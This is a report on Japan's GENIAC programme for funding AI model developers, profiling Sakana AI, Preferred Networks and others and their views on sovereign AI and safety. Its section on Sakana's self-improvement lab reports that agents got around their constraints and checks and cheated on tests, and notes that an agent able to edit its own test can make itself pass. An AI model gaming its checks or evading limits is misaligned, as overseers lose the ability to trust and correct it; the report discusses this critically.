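# The leaders of Japan's GENIAC-funded AI developers and their views on sovereign AI and safety

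## What GENIAC pays for, whom it has funded and what sovereign AI means in Japan

GENIAC (Generative AI Accelerator Challenge) is a Japanese government programme that helps companies and research institutes pay for the computing power to train AI models. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has run it since February 2024 with NEDO, an agency that funds industrial research on the ministry's behalf. The money goes mainly into foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that can serve as the basis for many products.

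This report covers eight of the developers GENIAC has funded: Sakana AI, Preferred Networks, the National Institute of Informatics, ELYZA, ABEJA, Stockmark, Kotoba Technologies and Fujitsu. People in Japan worry about depending on American models and chips. The usual name for the remedy is sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build, run or keep using without another country's permission. Politicians, officials and company leaders disagree about how much of it has to be Japanese.

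### How the money reaches a developer

GENIAC has awarded computing support in four rounds, called cycles. NEDO's guide for applicants, *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデル開発（GENIAC）」の公募要領* (2026), sets out the terms of the latest. An applicant must be a company or university in Japan with a research base in the country, though foreign organisations can join as partners if the project needs their expertise. NEDO pays half of the eligible costs for a large company and two thirds for a smaller one. Funding per project has no cap, but the whole round has a budget of about ten billion yen, or some 600 million yen each if split evenly among the 16 winners. Support normally lasts six months, but a developer that trains a model from scratch and also tests it with a customer can ask for up to a year.

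METI officials screen the proposals first. NEDO then runs a second review with outside experts, and a NEDO committee makes the final choice. The reviewers look at novelty, whether the performance targets are ambitious and realistic, the team's experience with large numbers of chips, and whether the applicant has secured a supplier of computing power. A trial with a user company earns extra points, and more if the company is abroad. Winners keep the rights to their results. They have to share know-how, for instance in blog posts or talks, but need not publish the model, code or data.

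Two of the rules matter for sovereignty. The first is METI's definition of a foundation model, given in its note on computing resources, *計算リソースについて*. A model counts if the developer trained it from scratch, continued the pre-training of an existing model (including a foreign one), or fine-tuned (lightly adapted) a model that someone else built in Japan. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. A firm can therefore start from an American or Chinese model and still receive Japanese public money, as long as it continues that model's pre-training.

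Under the other rule, each developer has to find its own computing power on the market. Applicants state on the application form which cloud vendor they expect to use and what yen-to-dollar rate they assume, which suggests that some of the money goes to vendors that charge in dollars. An executive of Amazon Web Services Japan was one of the suppliers' speakers at the event where METI presented the results of cycle 2.

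### From general language models to factory data

Cycle 1 ran from February to August 2024 and supported ten developers: the eight covered here, the self-driving company Turing and the University of Tokyo. Cycle 2 ran from October 2024 to April 2025 with 20 projects, and cycle 3 from August 2025 to March 2026 with 24. METI announced the 16 projects of cycle 4 on 4 June 2026 in *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026). That cycle began in July. Rakuten, Ricoh, Mercari and Toyota's software subsidiary Woven have also received support.

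GENIAC's focus has shifted from general-purpose models toward models for specific industries. According to METI's project sheets, ELYZA promised in cycle 1 to build a general-purpose model that would match global ones and handle Japanese well. Cycle 2 already included projects for the anime and drug industries alongside general ones. The projects selected for cycle 4, listed in NEDO's *「ポスト5G情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発(GENIAC)」実施予定先一覧*, include models for car repair, surgery, self-driving taxis and searching second-hand goods. METI has renamed the track on its programme site to match, from "Generative AI Foundation Model Development" to "Domain-Specific Model Development".

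Around this core the ministry has added three new kinds of support, or reshaped old ones, for 2026. It described them in METI's *「ＧＥＮＩＡＣ」の今後の公募に関する検討状況について* (2025), a preview for applicants:

- Robot models, including models for vehicles and drones. The subsidy rates are the same as for computing power, projects can run for up to three years, and a trial in the place where the machine will work is compulsory.
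- "AI-Ready" data, which means putting factory records and similar material into a form that a model can learn from. NEDO pays the full cost, up to 500 million yen, and the developer must publish its method in enough detail for others to copy.
- Data ecosystems, where NEDO pays up to 1.5 billion yen (2 billion in exceptional cases) for datasets that the recipient must then offer widely to model developers.

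METI's *Selection of Nine R&D Themes* (2026), published in May, gives the ministry's reasons. It says that companies' own data will matter more from now on because developers have already used much of the public web, and that robots could relieve a labour shortage caused by an ageing population. It also mentions economic security. GENIAC spreads modest sums over many developers. Outside the programme, the government is giving 387.3 billion yen to Noetra, a SoftBank-backed company that is to build a domestic model for controlling robots, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* (2026). That is nearly forty times the budget of cycle 4.

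GENIAC also runs a community for developers, with a Slack workspace, seminars and sessions that introduce them to investors and possible customers. Its prize contest, GENIAC-PRIZE, offered 800 million yen in prizes in its first edition.

| Developer | Leader | GENIAC support | Subject of the funded work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI | David Ha, co-founder and CEO; Ren Ito, co-founder | Cycles 1 and 4 | AI agents suited to Japanese institutions, customs and working language (cycle 4) |
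| Preferred Networks | Toru Nishikawa and Daisuke Okanohara, co-founders | Cycles 1 to 4 (the first two through its subsidiary Preferred Elements); robot models | Large dataset and language model (cycle 2); compact image-and-text model for autonomous devices (cycle 3); model of materials (cycle 4) |
| National Institute of Informatics (LLM-jp) | Sadao Kurohashi, director-general | Cycle 1; research partner in a cycle 2 project | Fully open Japanese language model with about 172 billion parameters |
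| ELYZA | Yuya Soneoka, founder and CEO | Cycle 1 | General-purpose model strong in Japanese |
| ABEJA | Yosuke Okada, founder and CEO | Cycles 1 to 4 | Compressing models for special uses (cycle 2); small model for AI agents (cycle 3); car maintenance agent (cycle 4) |
| Stockmark | Tatsu Hayashi, founder and CEO | Cycles 1 to 3; AI-Ready data | Models that read business documents and invent fewer answers |
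| Kotoba Technologies | Noriyuki Kojima, co-founder | Cycles 1 to 3 | Real-time speech models |
| Fujitsu | Kazushi Koga, head of the platform business | Cycle 1 | Models that turn text into a web of linked facts and reason over it, for regulated industries |

The English version of METI's *List of developers selected for the computational resource support program*, which covers cycle 2, does not list Kotoba. It lists a "KK Technologies" with a project on real-time Japanese speech, which is almost certainly Kotoba with its name mistranslated. ELYZA has had more access to public money than its single cycle suggests, because its owner, the telecoms group KDDI, won support in cycle 4 and in the robot track.

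The National Institute of Informatics has also had an indirect effect, because in cycle 3 a medical company, Precision, based its own model on a version of LLM-jp, according to NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システムの開発(GENIAC)」実施予定先一覧*.

### What "sovereign" means

Some influential people in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party think Japan should not aim for the most obvious kind of sovereign AI, a general-purpose model that Japanese developers trained themselves. Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawmaker who helped to design the party's AI policy, said in January 2026 that Japan does not want to compete directly with models such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. He would rather have local models, trained for specific uses, that complement foreign general-purpose ones (Kwaak, 2026, *Japan not seeking domestic AI replacement of US foundation models*).

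Four months later, the Liberal Democratic Party made this a doctrine in its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), which proposes replacing "Sovereign AI" with "AI Sovereignty" and warns against "Made-in-Japan Fundamentalism". The paper argues that Japan gains little from owning a domestic model if it depends on others for chips, cloud services or electricity, and that no country can sensibly make everything. It therefore recommends that Japan keep real autonomy in defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and frontier research, and use the world's best technology elsewhere. It also recommends that Japan make itself hard to do without through the chip-making equipment and wafers it already exports.

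There is an obvious weakness in the idea of complementing foreign models, which is that it works only for as long as the foreign half stays available. The party's answer is substitutability: Japan should always have another supplier to turn to. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Sovereign AI After Fugu* develops a similar thought from Fugu, a Sakana AI product that shares out work among several models, and treats sovereignty as resilience more than as ownership. Fujitsu prefers to speak of control. In 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *外部AIに、企業の“頭脳”を預けてよいか？*, a sponsored page, it describes sovereign AI as AI that its users can control themselves, which makes it a question for each company as much as for the state. (All of these definitions suit the people who offer them. That doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to look at what each developer actually holds.)

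One way to do that is to ask, for each of five layers, what Japan would still control if a foreign supplier withdrew.

1. **Chips.** Those already installed keep working. Replacements and expansion stop.
2. **Data centres.** A foreign cloud company can close an account even if the machines stand in Tokyo.
3. **Pre-trained weights.** Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever holds a copy can run it. A developer that built on a foreign open model keeps what it has downloaded and loses only the later versions.
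4. **Post-training.** This is the further training that adapts a model to instructions, a language, a trade or a set of values. A firm that did this work itself still has the skill and the data, but it needs a model to apply them to.
5. **The service that users reach.** If it calls a foreign model over the internet, it can fail within hours.

GENIAC mostly affects the third and fourth layers. It pays for the use of chips and data centres but does not give Japan control over either.

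### Eighteen days in June

The fifth layer failed in June 2026, though Japan's access to American models was widening at the start of that month. On 2 June the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced that the Japanese government and some Japanese financial institutions would join Anthropic's Project Glasswing (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, 2026). The project gave selected organisations early access to Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos, so that they could repair their software. The digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, called the announcement "a major step forward" (Asia News Network, *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence*). A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to the public.

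On 12 June, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied. It explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government believed it had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that this justified a recall, arguing that the technique had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

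The programmer Simon Willison had a script send Fable a greeting about once a minute. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, logged the first failure at 9:59 that evening, Washington time, which was 10:59 on Saturday morning in Japan. The journalist Hiroaki Kojima sat down that morning to try the new model and lost access before noon, as he recounts in 小島 (2026), *米国AI依存の危うさ Fable禁輸で“ソブリンAI”注目集める*. The US Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access the next day.

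Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so the practical damage was limited. But the episode showed that a dispute between an American company and its own government can cut off Japanese users in under five hours, without any quarrel with Japan. A firm running a model on its own servers would have been unaffected, though its model would presumably have been weaker.

Hiroki Habuka, a senior policy fellow on AI in Japan's Cabinet Office, discusses a shift in the government's definition of sovereign AI after the June order in the CSIS podcast *Japan's Take on AI Sovereignty with Hiroki Habuka*. His earlier account, as summarised in ECDPM's *Can Japan teach Europe how to balance AI development with democratic values?*, accepted American chips for the time being and emphasised domestic models trained on Japanese language and ethics. Most likely, continuity of access has become a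 higher priority, alongside language and culture. The order may be only part of the reason, since the ruling party had written about "resistance to disruption" in May, and in December 2025 METI had announced the project that became Noetra's. By October the Digital Agency was planning to buy domestic foundation models for Gennai, the AI system it is rolling out to some 180,000 civil servants, according to 吳 (2026), in *日本推動AI主權戰略 運算國產化、數據安全打造科技新局*.

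### What safety duties come with the money

NEDO's selection criteria for cycle 4 contain no item on AI safety. Applicants must not infringe the intellectual property in data or existing models. They must also guard against leaks by limiting who can access the core technology, giving those employees reason to stay, and binding partners to secrecy. These duties protect Japan's investment but don't require applicants to assess whether the model is dangerous. GENIAC still funds some safety work, such as a cycle 4 project by the company Elith on guardrails for AI in finance. In cycle 1, Kotoba committed to considering safety before it released its small speech models.

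Japanese law adds few binding requirements for AI developers. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 gave a legal basis to official guidelines and to the Japan AI Safety Institute, which works on methods for evaluating models, but it sets no fines for developers. The government relies on existing laws and voluntary guidance for businesses to address concrete harms, an approach Habuka describes in CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*.

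One theme of GENIAC-PRIZE uses prize money rather than rules to encourage people to identify risks in generative AI and develop ways to reduce them. It offers 70 million yen for first place, 50 million for second and 30 million for third, according to a flyer from NEDO (2026). First place in the theme on speeding up government paperwork was worth 100 million yen.

Abroad, the government has asked for cooperation on AI without binding itself. On 9 November 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi joined a French-hosted meeting online and spoke about cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). She did not sign the resulting declaration, according to Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026). The declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for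 AI safety and security* (2026), commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether any of the eight Japanese developers signed.

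## Sakana AI: David Ha, Ren Ito and the case for doing more with less compute

Sakana AI has tried to compete in AI without pre-training very large models, the biggest expense in the field. David Ha, Ren Ito and Llion Jones founded the company in Tokyo in July 2023. *Sakana* is Japanese for fish, and Ha likes to say that intelligence lies in the school rather than the single fish. In practice, the company has worked on getting existing models to work together and using AI to search for better methods.

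Ha, the chief executive, ran interest-rate trading at Goldman Sachs in Japan and later led Google Brain's research team in Tokyo, according to Sakana AI. Ito, the chairman, is a former diplomat who worked on negotiations over the Japan–US security treaty, according to his profile in JST's *Can Tokyo be a global hub for AI development?* (2025). He then held senior posts at the online marketplace Mercari and the British company Stability AI. Jones, the chief technology officer, co-wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He now doubts that scaling it up will be enough, and in September 2026 the company set up a group to look for alternatives (Sakana AI, 2026). Takuya Akiba, the chief scientist, presented the company's plan to train its own language models.

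GENIAC helped Sakana AI with computing power in cycle 1, which the company announced as a government supercomputing grant, and is supporting its work on AI agents suited to Japan in cycle 4. These are small sums for the company. By its latest funding round, the Series B, Sakana AI had raised about 66 billion yen (412 million dollars) in total, at a valuation of 432 billion yen. An even share of the cycle 4 budget would be less than 1% of that. Its investors include Google, Nvidia, Japan's three largest banks, Fujitsu and KDDI, which owns ELYZA.

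Ito has always had a low opinion of subsidies as AI policy. He told JST in 2025 that governments do more good by using AI themselves, and gave Dutch visa screening as an example.

### Know-how before models

Ha made his best-known remark on sovereignty at a Tokyo news conference in May 2025. The Japan Times reported him as saying that AI services could become "a bargaining chip for countries" as American foreign policy turned inward, and that Japan should know how to produce its own systems, especially in defence and cybersecurity. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models only partly supported his warning, since the US government asked Japan for nothing in return for access.

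In 2025, Ha asked for know-how. Ito had made a similar point two months earlier, telling JST that people talk about "homegrown AI" for security reasons, but that the ability to develop AI matters most. This position let both men argue for sovereignty without training a large model. In an AFP interview published by The Standard as *Top Japan start up Sakana AI touts nature inspired tech*, Ha said that a new company doing what everyone else does has little chance of success, especially in Japan, where the resources for power-hungry data centres are scarce.

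In its Series B announcement, Sakana extended this to the whole country, writing that "the focus for Japan's model development should be in post-training". In the Japanese version, it explained that the main contest in AI was moving to post-training and that Japan could not realistically match American and Chinese spending on computing power.

Namazu is the product of that view. *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as a family of models that Sakana makes by adapting open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek to Japanese language, culture and business. If Meta and DeepSeek stopped releasing models, Sakana would keep its copies but slowly fall behind. It also had no say over what went into those models.

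### How Fugu works, and what it protects against

Sakana launched Fugu in June 2026, the month of the suspension. In the launch announcement, Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, the company offered frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Fugu does this by orchestration, which means using one model to divide a task among several others and combine their answers. A request goes through these steps:

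1. The customer's software sends the request to a single address, in the format that OpenAI's services use.
2. Fugu, which is itself a language model, judges whether it can handle the request alone. If so, it answers.
3. If not, it chooses models from a pool and gives each a part of the job, such as planning or carrying out the plan. It can also call further copies of itself.
4. It has the results checked.
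5. It merges them into one answer, which is all the customer sees.

Sakana trained Fugu to make these choices, so nobody has to write rules about which model gets which task. The standard version is designed for speed and lets customers exclude particular models, for example to keep their data from a certain supplier. Fugu Ultra draws on more models and is meant for long, difficult problems.

Sakana says that Fugu Ultra performs on a par with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview in coding, science and reasoning. It used the scores that rival developers had published, taking the higher one where both Anthropic models had a score. That is fair to Anthropic, but scores from different companies' test set-ups are only roughly comparable. There is less evidence from practical use. One engineer among nearly 500 early users reported that Fugu Ultra found more than twenty problems in code where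 other tools found about three, but he didn't say how many of the twenty were real. Sakana's defence team also came fifth in DIVER OSINT CTF 2026, a contest in finding information from public sources, and credited an agent that used Fugu.

Suppose a firm in Osaka uses Fugu to review its software, and one American supplier, say Anthropic, withdraws its models. Fugu then sends the work to other companies' models in its pool. The firm doesn't have to change anything, because its software still calls the same address. Reviews may get worse where Anthropic's model was best, but the service continues. Fugu's launch was a mild test of this, since neither Fable 5 nor Mythos Preview was in the pool.

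If the US government instead ordered every American company to stop serving Japan, Fugu would lose all the closed American models at once. It could still call open-weight models if Sakana had put them in the pool and ran them on machines it could keep using. Fugu itself would probably survive, because Sakana has trained a version of the coordinating model on Gemma 4, a Google model with downloadable weights, and reported that it coordinates as well as the earlier one.

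But it would have weaker models to coordinate. Some of the best evidence comes from JFinBench, a test Sakana built from recent Japanese financial qualification exams. Open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones on the main international benchmarks, but they still trail by a wide margin on JFinBench. So the loss would most affect the professional work in Japanese that Sakana's customers pay for.

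The main objection to Fugu as a route to sovereignty is that a single government has authority over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. As a former trader, Ha will know that spreading money over several assets protects an investor when one of them fails, but not when the same shock hits them all. Fugu likewise offers much weaker protection against action by that government than against the loss of one supplier.

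Sakana replies that the models in the pool are "entirely swappable" and that it will add open models and its own. That is a good answer to the charge that Fugu depends on any particular foreign model. Its answer to the larger charge is only as good as the substitutes, and in June 2026 Sakana had no model it had trained from scratch to add to the pool.

### Why Ha decided to train a model after all

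On 26 October 2026, at a symposium in Tokyo, Ha said Japan's AI sovereignty rests on three pillars: pre-training, post-training and orchestration. Namazu and Fugu already covered post-training and orchestration. Akiba then announced Sawara (a provisional name), a series of language models that Sakana will train from scratch. If all goes well, the company will release a small model in spring 2027, with a larger one to follow, according to its report on the event (Sakana AI, 2026).

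A year earlier, Sakana AI had told Japan to concentrate on post-training, but its position had since changed. Preferred Networks had been training its PLaMo models from scratch all along.

Ha's explanation starts with cost. He often says that foundation models are among the fastest-depreciating assets in history, and for three years this was a reason not to buy one. Now he draws the opposite conclusion, telling CNBC that training from scratch is becoming feasible, according to *Sakana AI CEO 称基础模型为贬值最快资产* (杨, 2026). Both conclusions can be right, but cheap training explains only how Sakana can afford Sawara, not why it should want it. If a model loses most of its value within a year or so, a company that trains one has to keep paying for replacements, while a company that rents can simply switch.

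The better explanation is what government customers ask for. According to Faisal, Ha told TechCrunch that public agencies often want to audit the training data, customise the model and run it on their own premises. He also complained that open-weight models tend to be biased towards their makers and may refuse questions about Japanese politics. Stenlund (2026), in *Japans drag mot USA och Kina*, adds from the same interview that Ha does not think Japan can take access to American and Chinese models for granted in security-sensitive work. Namazu can meet some of these demands, because Sakana can correct a bias or a refusal in post-training, and a customer can in principle run an open-weight model on its own premises. But post-training doesn't let a defence official check what DeepSeek put into the original training data. Fugu can't run on an isolated network as long as it calls closed models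 over the internet.

Sakana also has other motives. Ha said pre-training was the only thing Sakana still needed to become "a full-stack company", and he wants models designed for agents from the start to use in the company's research. A domestic model might also make Sakana more attractive to investors before a stock market listing. *Sakana AI Eyeing Japan, U.S. IPO in Autumn 2027* (2026) reported plans for one. Ha says the reported timing is speculative, though he expects to list in Japan eventually. Government demand probably mattered most, since it is the only one of these motives that a foreign model could not satisfy.

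Ha seems to have changed his mind more about how to reach his goal than about the goal itself. In 2025 he wanted Japan to have the know-how, and he has since come to think that the know-how includes pre-training.

It is early to judge the result. Sakana has not disclosed Sawara's size or design, and accounts differ on when training starts. Faisal gives November, while EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026) gives December. The company intends to publish the small model's weights. If it does, any Japanese organisation with suitable machines could run Sawara whatever a foreign supplier did. Sakana would also have the data and experience to train a successor, but it would still need chips, and none of Ha's three pillars covers chips or data centres. Ha concedes that a domestic model will not end Japan's reliance on foreign AI. He expects Japan to keep using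 American systems and to want alternatives alongside them.

### The defence business

Sakana's interest in defence predates Sawara. In March 2025 it won one of three awards in a 60-company competition run jointly by the American and Japanese defence establishments, and it called this a first step. It then worked for the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications on detecting disinformation. In July 2026 the Ministry of Defense gave the company a research contract on using AI to combine intelligence from many sources.

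On 27 November 2026 Sakana AI founded a subsidiary, Sakana Defense, with Ito as chairman and chief executive. The subsidiary wants orders for AI in drones and in the Self-Defense Forces' command and control systems, according to Jiji Press's *Japan's Sakana AI Sets Up Defense-Related Unit* (2026), and a Sakana model is already a candidate for use in command and control. Keeping this work in a separate company is meant to make classified information easier to protect.

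Sakana AI (2026) argued for a stronger form of sovereignty in its case for the new company than Fugu ever offered. It said Japan needs to develop, own and operate a growing number of critical defence technologies itself, and that a domestic firm with deep roots in the country's society, language and geography should do the work. Sakana's argument has changed since 2025, along with its customers. Ito told JST that year that the idea was to build "a company with world-class technology that just happens to be in Japan", and that he didn't want to concentrate on problems specific to the country.

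Sakana has ties to American intelligence that seem at odds with Ha's worry, in May 2025, about American leverage. In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies, took part in the company's Series B. In autumn 2026 Sakana appointed two Americans as senior advisers: Michael Rogers, a retired admiral who once ran the National Security Agency, and Tom Moran, a former CIA station chief. These ties don't let the American government turn off a model that runs on a Japanese military network. Japan and the United States are allies, and such advisers can help a young company learn how to handle secrets and win trust. But a buyer who shares Ha's worry has good reason to ask what rights In-Q-Tel received with its shares.

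Sakana AI has a written policy on weapons. It takes technical and contractual measures so that its products do not serve "as a means for the autonomous use of lethal force", and it cites Japan's constitution and strictly defensive military doctrine as further limits. This commitment is more concrete than most of what the company says about safety, because a contract term can bind a customer. But it covers only autonomous force, so it would not rule out a system that recommends targets to a human operator, even if the operator had only seconds to decide.

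### Self-improving AI and what Sakana promises about it

Akiba's team is developing Sawara within the Recursive Self-Improvement Lab, which the company opened in June 2026. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, in repeated rounds. *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, Sakana AI's announcement of the lab, describes four phases. In the first, the company will build models designed for agents from the outset. In the second, those models will carry out whole research projects on their own. In the third, agents will write, test and verify the code of the models they run on, which starts a cycle of upgrades. The fourth, "Democratized AI", is the spread of these methods to countries and institutions that could never afford the largest computing clusters.

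Sakana has already built early versions of some of this. The AI Scientist comes up with research ideas, runs the experiments, writes the papers and reviews them; *Nature* published the work in March 2026. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a joint project with researchers at the University of British Columbia, maintains a growing collection of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, more than doubled, rising by 30 percentage points. The agents were improving the software around a language model, whereas the third phase requires improving the model itself, which is harder and more consequential.

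The lab's work is also Sakana's fullest case for doing more with less compute. Its program ShinkaEvolve solved hard optimisation problems after trying only 150 candidate solutions. Another agent, ALE-Agent, won a programming contest with 804 human participants at a computing cost of about 1,300 dollars. These are impressive results for the money, but Sakana credits ALE-Agent's win to "massive inference-time scaling" in one part of its announcement and denies in another that it came from using more inference (computing power spent while a model works on a problem). More importantly, systems of this kind run on language models that are usually very expensive to train, so part of the saving is compute that another company has already paid for. Sawara will be a better test because Sakana has to pay for the pre-training too.

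Sakana openly lists what has gone wrong: improvement loops that drift away from their starting conditions, changes that pass benchmarks but fail in use, and agents that find ways around their constraints. Its papers on The AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine had already recorded agents getting around limits and checks. Sakana calls such failures the central engineering problem of self-improvement. In response, it promises to publish openly, including negative results, and to build in "verifiable safeguards from the start".

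Outsiders can check the promise to publish more easily than the vaguer promise of safeguards, and Sakana has some record here. After an error in a 2025 paper, Ha gave an interview about the company's haste and about AI that cheats on its tests. But the company has not committed to reporting any particular kind of failure or to meeting a deadline. To verify a safeguard, an outsider would need to know what it is meant to prevent, who checks it and what happens when it fails. Sakana's announcement includes none of these details, nor a point at which a self-improvement loop has to stop.

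Sakana AI (2026) offered a more exact idea in November, when it introduced a Security Research Group. The group wants to study, among other questions, how to check an automated software fix against criteria "the automation itself cannot rewrite", and how to undo the fix quickly if something goes wrong. Such criteria would also safeguard a self-improving system, because an agent that can edit its own test can make sure it passes. For now this is a research question about repairing software, and the company has not said that it applies the rule to the lab's own loops.

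Meanwhile, people at the leading American companies had begun to ask for a slower pace. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown. The lab's announcement came before both calls, so it was not a reply to either. But in October Ha was still planning to refine Sakana's models in a self-improvement loop run by The AI Scientist. Ito has joined a United Nations committee on "AI for Good" as a founding member, so the company is represented in at least one international discussion.

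If Sakana's approach worked, it would be harder to slow the development of self-improving AI. Governments can hope to slow it mainly because it seems to need enormous computing clusters, which few companies own and which are difficult to hide. Sakana wants to show that modest computing power is enough, and then to spread the methods widely. That is attractive for a country with Japan's resources, but governments would have many more laboratories to watch and could no longer count on limits on computing power to slow them down.

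## Preferred Networks and the National Institute of Informatics: leaders who train models from scratch

Preferred Networks had been training language models from scratch for about three years when Sakana AI announced Sawara. The Tokyo company also designs AI chips and makes robots. Its founders, Toru Nishikawa and Daisuke Okanohara, started a software company as graduate students in 2006 and set up Preferred Networks in 2014, according to their *Co-Founders' Message*.

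Nishikawa was chief executive until 26 November 2025, when he became chairman and Okanohara, the chief technology officer, succeeded him. According to Preferred Networks' *Notice Regarding Title Changes*, Okanohara now runs the development of technology and its use by customers, while Nishikawa handles governance and long-term strategy. Okanohara has made the company's fullest public case for domestic AI.

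### How GENIAC drew the company into language models

In 2022 Preferred Networks thought language models needed too much computing power to be a realistic business. Its researcher Shuji Suzuki recalled in GENIAC's *Challengers Taking on Generative AI to Shape the Future* (2025) that the company committed to them the next year, after learning that GENIAC was coming. His account is unusually direct evidence that the subsidy changed what a company did, although it comes from an interview on the programme's own website.

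In cycle 1, the company's subsidiary, Preferred Elements, trained PLaMo-100B, a model with 100 billion parameters (individual weights). The team had time for only one training run, so that run had to succeed. The project also included a test of pre-training at ten times that size, according to Preferred Networks' *PFE to Develop 100B Multimodal Foundation Model* (2024).

The main lesson was that the training data mattered a great deal. For cycle 2, the team used PLaMo-100B and other in-house models to produce a dataset of about 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, in Japanese and English, some fifty times the size of Japanese Wikipedia. The team wanted a small model that handled Japanese better than PLaMo-100B at less than a tenth of the computing cost. An 8-billion-parameter model passed the original targets so early that the company and NEDO agreed to drop a more complicated design.

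Cycle 3 of GENIAC funded a compact model that works with images and text. Okanohara has reported a score of 85.2 for it on visual tasks, against 81.6 for a Chinese Qwen3 model with about thirty times as many parameters. Preferred Networks chose the comparison, but the result fits its aim of putting AI into machines that can't carry a large computer. In 2026 GENIAC is supporting the company's work on robots and a model of materials. Preferred Networks already has customers in both fields. More than 150 organisations use Matlantis, its simulator of how atoms behave, and it sells a robot that carries loads around workplaces.

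Public bodies have supplied data as well as money. NICT, a state research institute for communications, has collected 70 billion Japanese web pages and worked with Preferred Networks on models with 2, 8 and 31 billion parameters. According to NICT, they published the weights, and Preferred Networks used the models to build the trial version of PLaMo 3.0 Prime, released in March 2026.

### Okanohara's six reasons

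In slides for a talk at the Ministry of Finance in April 2026, Okanohara began with the arguments against developing AI in Japan. Anyone can pay to use the best foreign models, and many strong open-weight models are available. A leading model costs tens to hundreds of billions of yen to build and may be worse than the open ones. He then gave six reasons for Japan to continue developing its own AI anyway. Some are reasons to train models from scratch, but Japan could address others by adapting an open-weight model, as Sakana AI does with Namazu.

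1. Japan should be able to keep using AI if a foreign supplier changes its terms. Adapting an open-weight model is enough for this as long as foreign developers keep releasing good ones.
2. Some organisations don't want to send confidential information abroad. Okanohara pointed out that cloud providers can analyse what users type, and that Anthropic has published a large analysis of this kind. An open-weight model running on a machine in Japan deals with this as well as PLaMo does.
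3. Foreign services add to Japan's digital deficit, the amount by which its payments abroad for digital services exceed its earnings. By Okanohara's rough estimate, the model's provider receives 25% of what users spend, while chips and their manufacture take 40%. An open-weight model also avoids the provider's share. Neither kind of model avoids the cost of the chips.
4. A foreign model may favour a particular state or ideology. Post-training can correct the biases a developer notices. Training from scratch also gives the developer control over the ones it hasn't noticed, provided that it doesn't fill its dataset with text written by foreign models.
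5. AI in Japan should preserve the variety of the language and respect the country's social norms. This takes a lot of Japanese text, which a developer can also add by continuing the pre-training of a foreign model. Starting from scratch may work better, but the difference is one of degree.
6. Japan needs people who know how to build models, because chips and data alone won't produce one quickly. Here there is no substitute for training from scratch.

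So the case for PLaMo depends mostly on the last reason and partly on the fourth. Okanohara's worry about supply is also an argument for know-how when it extends to future models. Like Ha, he warned that access to AI could become leverage in negotiations, and cited an American proposal to make countries that buy many AI chips invest in the United States. He also expected many future models to stay private, as Mythos was then. Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June suggests he was too pessimistic, but the suspension a few days later was the kind of interruption he had in mind.

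Even if Japan needs to train models to keep the know-how, it could do so with fewer teams. Preferred Networks, the National Institute of Informatics, NICT, SoftBank and NEC have all built large models of their own. Okanohara put Chinese models a few months behind American ones, and those of Japan, South Korea, France and others about a year behind. A customer who chooses a Japanese model over a Chinese open-weight one may therefore give up more than half a year of progress, though probably less for work in Japanese.

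### Noetra: a trillion yen for one model family

Much more public money is going to Noetra, the SoftBank-backed developer of models for robots, under a project called FRONTia. FRONTia is separate from GENIAC, although METI hopes to use what GENIAC's developers have learned and the datasets they build. NEDO commissions the work from Noetra and AIST, a national research institute, for five years, rather than subsidising developers' own projects. NEDO argued in its *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画* that the initial investment was too large for private companies alone. It also worried that foreign developers would effectively decide how much electricity Japanese AI uses, a serious concern because Japan imports most of its energy.

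The 387.3 billion yen already announced covers the first year, and the total is to reach one trillion yen, according to IDC's *Japan’s National AI Infrastructure* (2026). NEDO will review the project every year and can stop it. Noetra has 44 investors. Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda are the core members, and Preferred Networks, Sakana AI and Fujitsu are among the others.

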